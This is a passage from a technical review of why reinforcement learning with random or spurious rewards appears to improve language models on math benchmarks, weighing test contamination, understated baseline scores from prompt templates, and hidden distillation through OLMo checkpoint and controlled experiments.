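*Reasoning or Memorization?* also measured how often a model's continuation contained the right answer. When given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 53.6% of the time and Llama3.1-8B did so 2.4% of the time. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Llama base model got only 1.6% right when it saw the whole problem. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer control. It correctly answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept nearly three quarters.

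A model can score low on the completion test even if its pretraining corpus contained the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of MATH-500, but Qwen3-8B, the chat model Alibaba built from it, completed only 5.8%. Post-training can evidently make memorised text much harder to detect.

### Random arithmetic

To test whether leaked problems explain the gains from spurious rewards, the same researchers wrote a program that generates problems no corpus could contain. It joins integers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using random addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The resulting set, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps.

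A typical answer is 6490.42220471333, which a model will almost never match exactly. The correct reward therefore gives partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the true value $b$, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right).$$

An answer of 6490.9 to this problem would score about 0.76, while 6500 would score about 0.50 because it would lose all the credit for absolute error and almost none for relative error.

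The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing in each case. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. The model made some small gains on five-step problems, which the researchers attributed to learning the answer format, but these faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which are higher for worse answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

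The paper concludes that the spurious gains on MATH-500 come from contamination and not from mathematical strength. Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out mathematical strength. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is good at competition problems but gets worse at arithmetic as the number of steps grows. If random rewards only amplify what a model already does well, they should also fail on ten-step arithmetic. Random rewards don't always fail on clean arithmetic either, since Mao and colleagues found large gains in OLMo 2.

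The researchers also compared the model's answers before and after training on random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.60 for MATH-500 and about 0.25 for RandomCalculation. They take this as a sign of recall, but a model will also repeat itself when it solves a familiar type of problem by a standard method, and two attempts at a long calculation can diverge at the first wrong digit.

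### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes that training with spurious rewards activates a pathway inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B to answers it had already memorised. This would explain why the base model didn't give those answers before training.

The first evidence is a change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the $T$ tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, each based on the question and the tokens before it, its perplexity on that answer is

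$$(p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T},$$

so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. As the model trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers infer that Qwen was getting better at producing stored answers and worse at modelling language in general.

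To locate the change, they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and checked whether this recovered the trained model's correct answers. Copying the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that are thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge, worked better than copying the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 of 28 and then dropped sharply. Based on this and other measurements, the researchers named layers 18–20 the "anchor", which triggers recall, and layers 21 onward "adapters", which adjust to the anchor's signal.

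They then put the original MLP weights back into parts of the trained model. On MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% when they restored layers 18–20, and by 6 points when they restored layers 21–22. Accuracy barely changed on questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training. On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the questions training had fixed stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored.

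This is decent evidence that those layers matter to the gains, but it is less clear whether they retrieve memorised answers. The "leaked" questions are ones that the model got wrong before training, so the original model should score close to zero on them, but it scored 78% on those from MATH-500 in the layer experiment. The researchers attribute this to contamination that was already there. A change of prompt or sampling between the two measurements could also explain the score, in which case many of the "leaked" questions would be ones that the model could already answer under better conditions.

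Their second contaminated test set, Minerva Math, is also an odd choice. They picked it because spurious rewards raised scores on it so much. Restoring layers 18–20 lowered accuracy on its leaked questions from 88% to 72%. But in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of Minerva Math's problems. Either the model had memorised these answers without the wording of the questions, or the layers do something other than retrieve memorised answers.

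A more selective test suggests that the anchor plays a modest role. The researchers trained a detector on layer 19 and halved the activity of 50 neurons there whenever it flagged a question. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. The detector flagged nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so it does respond to something particular to the older MATH-500 set, but the model still answered 109 of the questions correctly. Memory of those answers may be spread over other parts of the network, or the model may not have been recalling them at all.

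The results on Qwen3-8B are mixed. The model could complete test problems, and its internal predictions of the answer rose and fell across the layers much as they did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But copying activity between its trained and untrained versions produced no recovery in the middle layers, and the MLPs had their largest effect at layer 33, not 21 or 22. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of an anchor in any of the tests. But neither model had improved much under spurious rewards, so there was little gain to trace.

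### Starting scores that depend on the prompt

The second explanation is that researchers measured the gain from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the ones on spurious rewards and on training with a single example. They found that in most of them the starting scores were well below those in Alibaba's own reports or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in someone else's test.

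Many of their standardised scores come from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who tested many models with the same software and tuned the settings for each. The differences on MATH-500 are large:

| Training | Model | Starting score in the paper | Standardised starting score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format reward (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% |
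| Random reward (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% |
| Correct reward (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% |
| One example (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% |

When measured against the standardised score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from the format reward disappears. The one-example model still gains about 22 points.

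However, these subtractions mix two ways of testing. A better prompt or a more forgiving answer checker might also have raised the trained models' scores, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without retesting the models. Published scores can also be too high or too low. When Tu and colleagues retested released models, one scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with the 46.7% its developers had reported, while another scored 6.4 points higher on AMC than reported.

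Hochlehnert and colleagues avoid the mixing by testing base models and trained models in the same way. Three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the base model. Reinforcement learning with informative rewards therefore does improve Qwen beyond a fair starting score. On AIME 2025, the same three models changed by −0.9 to +2.0 points, which is within the noise. None of them was trained on random rewards, so these results don't settle whether random rewards add anything.

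Much of the understatement comes from the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a question, such as markers for each speaker's turn and an instruction to reason step by step. Chat models need it because they trained with it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the Qwen2.5-Math base models did far better on MATH-500 without it:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
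|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |

The same 7-billion-parameter model can thus score anything from zero to 69% before any reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen's chat template lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.2% to 50.6%, and the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 67.6% to 40.0%. The instruction-tuned versions of both models lost less than two points. According to the paper, the apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from reinforcement learning largely bring it back to its score without the template. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training with random rewards raised the model's score to 70.8%, about what it scores when given only the question.

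Shao and colleagues report in Spurious Rewards that a prompt of meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. It beat every established prompt they tried. Without any training, the filler raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did. The filler can't have taught the model any mathematics, and it may help just because it isn't the default prompt.

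The template also interferes with the model's recall. Given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% with it. If reinforcement learning teaches the model to work normally inside the template, it may therefore restore both memorised answers and real problem-solving. Contamination and an understated starting score could then both contribute to the same gain.

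### Leaked problems and distilled methods

Text from a teacher model can leak a test problem without copying its wording. Suppose an engineer uses a teacher to rewrite known problems, and the one about $2^{24}$ becomes: "16,777,216 is the $n$th power of a whole number for how many values of $n$ above 1?" Since 16,777,216 is $2^{24}$, the answer is still 7. A student trained on the new version might reproduce the memorised 7 when given the original, but it would probably fail the completion test because its training data never included the original wording. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss this kind of overlap. The completion rates are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how much of MATH-500 reached Qwen.

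If the teacher changes the exponent to 36, the answer becomes 8, and recalling that answer does not help on the test. The student can still reuse the method, which is to count the divisors of the exponent that are greater than 1. This is distillation by any definition, and the student has learned some real number theory. It has also practised on a near copy of a test problem, so its MATH-500 score will overstate its general mathematical ability. If a corpus contains enough such variants, the same text is both contamination and hidden distillation.

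Even an exact completion of a test problem doesn't show who wrote the solution that the model trained on. A leaked question could have reached Qwen2.5-Math in one of the question-answer pairs that Qwen2-72B-Instruct tidied up. After completing a test problem, the Qwen models often wrote an orderly solution, sometimes with Python in it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* takes this as a sign that the corpus paired the problems with detailed solutions. The Python is a small clue to who wrote them, because the official solutions to MATH problems contain no programs. Solutions with Python would have come from somewhere else, possibly a teacher. But the model could also have recalled only the question and composed the solution itself. Researchers could investigate this by comparing what the model writes after a completed question with the official solution and with solutions by the likely teachers.

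The template results bear more directly on teacher-written text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that Alibaba trained on questions and answers joined into plain text. For a question $q$ followed by its answer $o$, pretraining then raises

$$\log p(q) + \log p(o \mid q).$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the question, the skill the completion test measures. The second rewards it for answering as soon as the question ends, without a template. One kind of page could therefore explain both findings, and Alibaba has said that chat models wrote such pages for Qwen2.5-Math.

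DeepSeek-V3-Base also fits this pattern. It was the least likely of the models in that study to answer a bare question, and its developer says that its corpus contained no deliberately added synthetic text. But it is only one model, and it differs from Qwen in many other ways. People also write questions followed by answers, in textbooks and on forums, so fluent answering without a template is good evidence of question-answer text in pretraining but much weaker evidence that a teacher model wrote it.

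Results on RandomCalculation can't distinguish hidden distillation from contamination, because both predict that random rewards will fail there. The ten-step expressions are freshly generated, so a model can't have memorised their answers, and any improvement from correct rewards did not come from recall. But a teacher's worked solutions mostly show how to choose a method, such as finding a cycle of remainders or counting divisors. In RandomCalculation the method is always the same, and success depends on getting every multiplication and division right, which code reasoning doesn't make much easier. A model that had learned many methods through distillation would therefore have little chance to use them, and random rewards would have no better habit to bring out.

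New problems in the style of the old tests would be more informative. On LiveMathBench, spurious rewards raised accuracy only slightly, but according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, mostly the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, since it couldn't have memorised the answers. Those abilities could include methods learned from a teacher or from human textbooks. The small gain also suggests that much of the improvement on MATH-500 depended on the model having already seen the problems or similar ones.

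## Training checkpoints of models whose data are public

Unlike Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI publishes both the training text of its OLMo models and their checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved partway through training. OLMo 2 has thousands of checkpoints. A researcher can take one from before OLMo 2 trained on a teacher's text and another from after, put both through the same reinforcement learning, and look up which text the model trained on in between.

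Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Olmo 3* that one reason to open up the whole process is to study how training data affects reinforcement learning.

### Teacher-written text in OLMo 2

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-stage training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Pretraining used 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web pages and the rest from code, academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. The researchers did not have a teacher model write any text for this stage, though the web pages may include some chatbot answers. They then ran mid-training three times on the same 50 billion tokens, in a different order each time, and averaged the parameters of the three resulting models.

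About a fifth of the mid-training mixture was mathematics, drawn from this collection of 10.7 billion tokens:

| Part | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM-MIND | 6.48 billion | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewriting synthetic word problems |
| Synthetic textbooks | 3.87 billion | Public collections of model-written textbooks |
| TuluMath | 230 million | GPT-4o, which wrote both problems and solutions |
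| Filtered mathematics and code | 86 million | Two existing datasets |
| Dolmino SynthMath | 29 million | Generated sums, GSM8K problems with new numbers, and rewrites by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| GSM8K training problems | 3 million | People |

Synthetic text made up about 99% of the collection, and one small Qwen model generated most of it. This complicates the usual contrast between Qwen, which improves with spurious rewards, and OLMo 2, which mostly doesn't, because OLMo 2 was partly trained on Qwen's output.

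The largest part began as TinyGSM, a set of 11 million synthetic grade-school problems with short Python programs as answers. Walsh and colleagues kept the programs that ran, wrote the value of each variable next to it, and had Qwen turn the result into worked solutions or conversations between two students. They converted the programs because the Python version hadn't helped in a trial. The conversion may also partly explain why the OLMo 2 base model never wrote Python in Shao and colleagues' tests.

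### Reasoning traces in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's mid-training mixture has 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of them as synthetic:

| Kind of text | Tokens | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2 billion | OLMo 2's collection (10.7 billion) and rewrites by Qwen3 (7.4 billion) |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 billion | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and an existing Nvidia collection |
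| Python | 10.0 billion | Model-rewritten versions of public code |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 billion | GPT-4.1, o4-mini and several existing collections |
| Instructions and responses | 6.1 billion | Existing collections, including 5 billion tokens made by putting older datasets into templates |

Reasoning traces are the long text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote about 1 billion tokens of these traces for Olmo 3, and GPT-4.1 lightly edited another 850 million from an existing dataset. The other 6.5 billion tokens came from collections that were already public. The names of two of these collections suggest that Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini wrote them, but the names of the rest aren't enough to identify who wrote them.

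Some of the new traces demonstrate specific skills, such as debugging a program or working backwards from an answer to the original problem. Ettinger and colleagues chose these skills partly because earlier research had linked them to better results from reinforcement learning. If Olmo 3 starts to check its work and backtrack during reinforcement learning, readers can see from the training data that teachers had already demonstrated both habits.

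The math data also includes near copies of benchmark problems. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the Allen Institute generated 100 similar ones, with solutions in Python and conversations about those solutions. Lambert suspected that Qwen had trained on similar text. The institute searched the finished mixture for test questions, but a search for matching phrases can miss a reworded problem.

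### Random rewards at successive checkpoints

Mao and colleagues used the public checkpoints to find out when OLMo 2 begins to respond to rewards. They took 25 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model from pretraining and 12 from one of its mid-training runs. The task was to solve simple arithmetic word problems, such as finding the change from $84 after buying three items at $8 each. A program generated 1,000 of these from templates, and the researchers kept 200 for testing.

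Each run made 500 updates with a version of GRPO, and each update used four answers to a single question. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. At each checkpoint, they ran the training four times with correct rewards and eight times with coin tosses. Some of the averages were:

| Checkpoint | Starting score | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
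|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens (last) | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Mid-training, 5 billion tokens (first) | 13.5% | +85.9 points | +26.8 points |
| Mid-training, 13 billion tokens | 19.0% | +80.4 points | −11.8 points |
| Mid-training, 42 billion tokens | 11.5% | +87.4 points | +20.4 points |
| Mid-training, 50 billion tokens (last) | 20.5% | +78.9 points | −6.7 points |

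Mao and colleagues divide this development into three stages. A "dormant" model gains from neither correct nor random rewards, a "receptive" model gains only from correct rewards, and an "autodidactic" model can also gain from random rewards.

Results with random rewards varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. At the first mid-training checkpoint, four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. Over all 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training, 35 reached 50% at one of the regular tests, but only 15 of those finished at or above it. By contrast, none of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining finished at 50% or above.

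The researchers increased the number of runs at the last mid-training checkpoint to 32. Three gained over 10 points, and 15 collapsed to 5% or less. This fits the flat response to random rewards that Shao and colleagues saw in the finished OLMo 2.

The timing partly supports hidden distillation. If the mixture was evenly shuffled, the first mid-training checkpoint had trained on about a billion tokens of mostly model-written mathematics, including about 630 million rewritten by Qwen. Large gains from random rewards appeared just after this text entered training. But the last checkpoint had trained on ten times as much of it, and random rewards lowered its average score. If the amount of teacher-written text determined the effect, the gains should have grown or at least lasted.

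The gains from correct rewards are harder for the hypothesis to explain. OLMo 2's last pretraining checkpoint, which had not yet trained on any commissioned teacher-written text, reached an average of 82% with correct rewards. At least on easy arithmetic, then, a base model can improve greatly through reinforcement learning without such text.

General ability doesn't explain everything either, if starting accuracy is the measure of it. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, the earlier one reached 5.3% on average and the later one 31.1%. Something useful had changed without showing up in the score, and it happened while the model was training almost entirely on web pages. (There were only four runs at each checkpoint, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

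Mao and colleagues saw a similar order of events on other tasks. In one, the model had to combine invented facts about where people live and who teaches whom. Correct rewards raised accuracy on this task to 97.5% at 462 billion tokens, when they still did little for arithmetic. Random rewards produced scores of up to 81% during mid-training. In Python programming, neither kind of reward helped much until mid-training. The best random-reward runs then solved 19% of the problems, though most of the others stayed near zero.

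### Two checkpoints trained on identical answers

A mid-trained model might gain more from random rewards simply because it writes better answers to reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues had the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each write a fixed set of answers, then trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within each comparison, the two models received the same answers and the same random rewards. The researchers repeated the experiment 16 times.

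With answers from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-trained model gained 4.5 points on average and the pretrained model gained 0.6. With answers from the mid-training checkpoint, the mid-trained model gained 13.7 points and the pretrained model gained 2.9. In the best result, a mid-trained model reached 80.0% using answers from a checkpoint that scored only 2.5% itself.

The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both models, so Chen and colleagues' misalignment model can't by itself explain why one gained more. Clipping can't be the cause either, because this version of the training didn't use it. The gains are less certain than they look, because only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test showed that the mid-trained model's score changed more, in either direction, when both models trained on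 the pretraining checkpoint's answers.

The scoring method matters even more. After answering a question, the pretrained model often invented another question and began to answer that as well. The usual scoring program could then pick up the wrong number. Mao and colleagues therefore also scored only the text before the first new question:

| Source of the answers | Model trained | Usual score, before → after | Score before any new question, before → after |
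|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretrained | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretrained | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

On the second measure, the pretrained model started out much better than the mid-trained one. Random rewards made the pretrained model worse and raised the mid-trained model to roughly the pretrained model's starting level. The first 5 billion tokens of mid-training may have disrupted how OLMo 2 presented its answers, and random updates may have sometimes repaired this. If so, the large gains at that checkpoint are weak evidence about skills absorbed from a teacher. The researchers caution that they haven't validated the second measure and that it may have its own problems.

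The study's most impressive gain came from the last pretraining checkpoint, which rose from 2.5% to an average of 82% with correct rewards. If its fair starting score was 41.5%, however, the improvement was closer to 40 points. Experiments on Qwen have the same problem of understated starting scores.

Format affected the scores of the successful random-reward runs too. The prompt asks for the final answer on a separate line after four hash signs. When the researchers required that line for an answer to count as correct, all 15 runs that had finished at 50% or above fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models often gave the right number but had stopped following the instruction.

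### Prompts made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues then took the last mid-training checkpoint and replaced the problem in each training question with random tokens, keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. They still tested the model on real problems. The best of 32 runs with random rewards scored 68.5%, up from 20.5%. When they also replaced the instruction with random tokens, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23.0%.

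The instruction made the model's scores more variable and lowered the average to 17.5%. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than 10 points, while none of the runs without it did. Only four of those 16 large changes were gains.

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. With the instruction and random tokens, its scores ranged from zero to 91.5%, and four of eight runs gained over 10 points. One Llama-3.1-8B run improved greatly, to 64.0%, and three collapsed. The gains in these runs can't come from memorised training questions, because the prompts contained no questions. The instruction to do mathematics was apparently enough to make the models produce something that looked like a solution, which chance rewards could then strengthen or weaken.

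### What a random reward can and cannot teach

It may seem obvious that coin tosses can't tell a model which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Let $X_t$ be the question at step $t$, $H_t$ everything that has happened in training so far, $C_t$ whether the model's answer is correct, and $R_t$ the reward. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then

$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0,$$

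where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Their theorem also covers the whole run. Suppose two copies of a model start with the same parameters and receive the same questions and coin tosses, but have different answer keys. In one key $7 \times 8$ is 56, and in the other it is 54. Both copies write the same first answer, because nothing has yet distinguished them. The reward doesn't depend on the key, so they get the same reward and make the same update. The same argument applies at every later step. The two copies finish with identical parameters, so the training can't have taught either of them which key is right.

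Researchers can still introduce information about correct answers after training by picking the best run. Choosing one of eight finished models conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, but that choice can determine whether the selected model scores 2.5% or 77.5%. Average gains don't have this problem, which is one reason to give them more weight than the highest scores.

The theorem doesn't say that random rewards leave a model's average accuracy unchanged. Suppose $\hat g$ is a random update with an average of zero, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $f(\theta)$ is some smooth measure of the behaviour of a model with parameters $\theta$. Then, for small steps,

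$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta + \eta \hat g) - f(\theta)\big] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)\big).$$

Here $\nabla^2 f$ describes how $f$ curves, and $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)$ describes how much the updates vary and in which directions. If $f$ curves upwards, random steps raise it on average. For example, a model at 13% might rise to 30% after a step one way and fall to 5% after the opposite step, for an average of 17.5%. If $f$ curves downwards, the average falls.

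This is another way for uninformative rewards to help, and it doesn't need clipping. It also fits how the gains appeared and disappeared between neighbouring checkpoints, since the curvature depends on the exact parameters. But it doesn't predict which checkpoints will gain, and measured accuracy isn't a smooth quantity.

The theorem shows that the reward in a successful random-reward run can't be the source of any of the model's knowledge, but not whether the model first learned arithmetic from Qwen's rewrites or from web pages.

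### Reinforcement learning from the Olmo 3 base model

Ettinger and colleagues ran their own experiments, called RL-Zero, on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. For mathematics, they assembled 13,300 problems, removing any that overlapped with the model's earlier training data or that the base model solved in eight out of eight attempts. They also wrote a simple prompt for the base model after finding that the usual chat-style templates worked much worse.

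With correct rewards, the model's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply over the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Its starting and final scores were close to those that DAPO's developers got with Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model that they trained for about ten times as many steps. The model's pass@32 also improved, which Ettinger and colleagues take as evidence that the training extended the model's abilities beyond its initial ones.

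The researchers then repeated the training with random rewards to check for contamination, since such rewards might bring out memorised solutions. All the benchmark scores stayed flat or got worse, so the researchers concluded that they had removed the test problems.

The same result counts against a simple version of hidden distillation. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture included 19 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics and 8 billion of reasoning traces, much of it written by stronger models. If random rewards reliably brought out whatever a model had absorbed from its teachers, they should have done so here. Teacher-written text is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It could still matter when combined with something else, such as a poor prompt that leaves room for easy improvement. Ettinger and colleagues had chosen a prompt that left less room for such improvement.

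Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They applied reinforcement learning to two early versions of the base model with different mid-training mixtures, one of which had too little reasoning data. The version trained on that mixture kept giving answers of about the same length and did not learn to backtrack or check them. The other version's answers grew longer during training. Since the reasoning data came from teacher models, this is the closest that either OLMo project comes to showing that teacher-written text changes what reinforcement learning achieves. But there was no third mixture with the same amount of reasoning written by people, so the first version may have lacked teacher-written text in particular or just long worked solutions by anyone.

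### Why random rewards worked in one study and not the other

Mao and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, and their results seem to contradict the Allen Institute's. When they trained the checkpoint from the end of mid-training with random rewards, its average score on their arithmetic problems rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. Four of eight runs gained over 10 points, and the best reached 90.0%.

The tasks were very different. The arithmetic problems take a line or two, and the researchers cut answers off after 96 tokens, whereas an AIME problem can take thousands of tokens and several ideas. Random updates might well lead a model to state a short calculation more clearly, but they are much less likely to improve a long argument. Scoring probably also contributed, since a model could raise its score a lot on the arithmetic problems by no longer adding a second question, while Ettinger and colleagues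 had already adapted their prompts to the base model.

Chance played a larger part in Mao and colleagues' study than in the other. They based each update on four answers to one question, so a few lucky coin tosses could move the model a long way. Larger batches average out much of that luck. In one small comparison, five of 15 runs gained over 10 points with groups of four answers, and none of 15 did with groups of eight. However, a larger exploratory search had found almost no difference between the two group sizes. The number of runs also matters. If half of all runs succeed, as they did for Mao and colleagues at the end of Olmo 3's mid-training, a researcher who tries only one has an even chance of missing the effect.

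The models also differed slightly. Mao and colleagues stopped at the end of mid-training, but the finished base model had trained on another 50 billion tokens to help it handle long documents. The response varied so much between neighbouring OLMo 2 checkpoints that this extra training could be enough to change the result.

### What else changes during mid-training

Even a perfectly consistent jump at the start of mid-training wouldn't show that teacher-written text had caused it. In OLMo 2, several other things change at the same point. The web pages are better filtered, the share of academic and encyclopaedic text rises, and human-written instructions and forum answers enter the mixture. Mathematics also makes up far more of the training text, regardless of who or what wrote it. The learning rate starts falling to zero, so each new batch changes the model less and its weights can settle.

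Mao and colleagues also tested four checkpoints of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face whose training data includes synthetic text. The first three improved little with either correct or random rewards. At the last one, after 10.75 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised the score from 3.0% to 54.0% in one run and 78.0% in the other, but all eight random-reward runs finished between 2.0% and 7.5%. So synthetic text didn't guarantee a response to random rewards in this model either. This is weaker evidence than the Olmo 3 control, since SmolLM2 is about a quarter the size of the OLMo models and may have been too weak at arithmetic to benefit from random rewards.

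Walsh and colleagues did separate some of these changes while they were choosing OLMo 2's mixture. They continued training from the end of pretraining with different data, letting the learning rate fall each time, and tested the results on 200 GSM8K problems:

| Additional training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| 50 billion tokens of the original pretraining mixture | 27.0% |
| 50 billion tokens with better-filtered web pages, code and reference works | 28.5% |
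| 50 billion tokens with filtered web pages, instructions and forum answers | 46.0% |
| 50 billion tokens with filtered web pages and mathematics written mostly by people | 52.0% |
| 3.2 billion tokens, half of them TinyGSM with Python solutions | 25.0% |
| 6.4 billion tokens, half of them TinyGSM as rewritten by Qwen | 65.5% |

With only 200 problems, differences of a few points could be noise, but the main pattern is clear. Neither a falling learning rate alone nor better web pages improved arithmetic. Mathematics written mostly by people raised the score by 23.5 points. Qwen's rewrites raised it by 37 points with about an eighth as much training, though they resembled the GSM8K problems much more closely than ordinary mathematical text does. The Python version of TinyGSM was also synthetic but didn't help, so the form of the solutions evidently mattered a great deal.

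These are scores before any reinforcement learning, so they can't separate hidden distillation from general ability.

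## Controlled experiments that vary what a model sees before reinforcement learning

We can't tell from OLMo 2's checkpoints which change mattered, because too much changed at once when mid-training began. Researchers who choose the text a model sees before reinforcement learning can vary one thing, keep the rest fixed, and then train every version with the same reinforcement learning.

### Arithmetic problems that no teacher model wrote

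Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems. A program wrote all of the problems and solutions, so the training data contained no text from a teacher model. For each problem, the program generated a network of quantities that depend on one another and turned it into a story, such as one about animals in zoos. Problems with more operations were harder. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step matched the network.

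In their first experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On the familiar problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt but never raised pass@128, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them at least once in 128 tries. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training only on problems near the top of that range didn't work as well, presumably because the model rarely earned a reward.

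The second experiment varied how much the models saw of one of two settings during pretraining. Pretraining included problems of every length in the first setting, but only two-operation problems in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they succeeded even on 20-operation problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

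If real models behave similarly, a small share of teacher-written text could make a large difference to later reinforcement learning. That makes even accidental sources, such as the chatbot answers in DeepSeek's web pages, harder to dismiss. But a program generated the 1% in this experiment, using the easiest problems available, and human textbooks also contain plenty of elementary examples. In the new setting, the models mostly reused solution structures from the familiar one on short problems, but built more structures of their own on long problems.

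Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training on worked solutions, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Spending most of the budget on mid-training gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of it on reinforcement learning after a short period of mid-training worked better. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these hardest problems.

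In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles with automatically generated solutions. With the same amount of compute, the model reached higher accuracy when they mixed the solutions into late pretraining and kept them in during reinforcement learning than when they used the solutions in a separate training stage. So mid-training can prepare a model for reinforcement learning without a teacher model, at least in very small models on artificial problems.

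### Changing the odds of a correct answer

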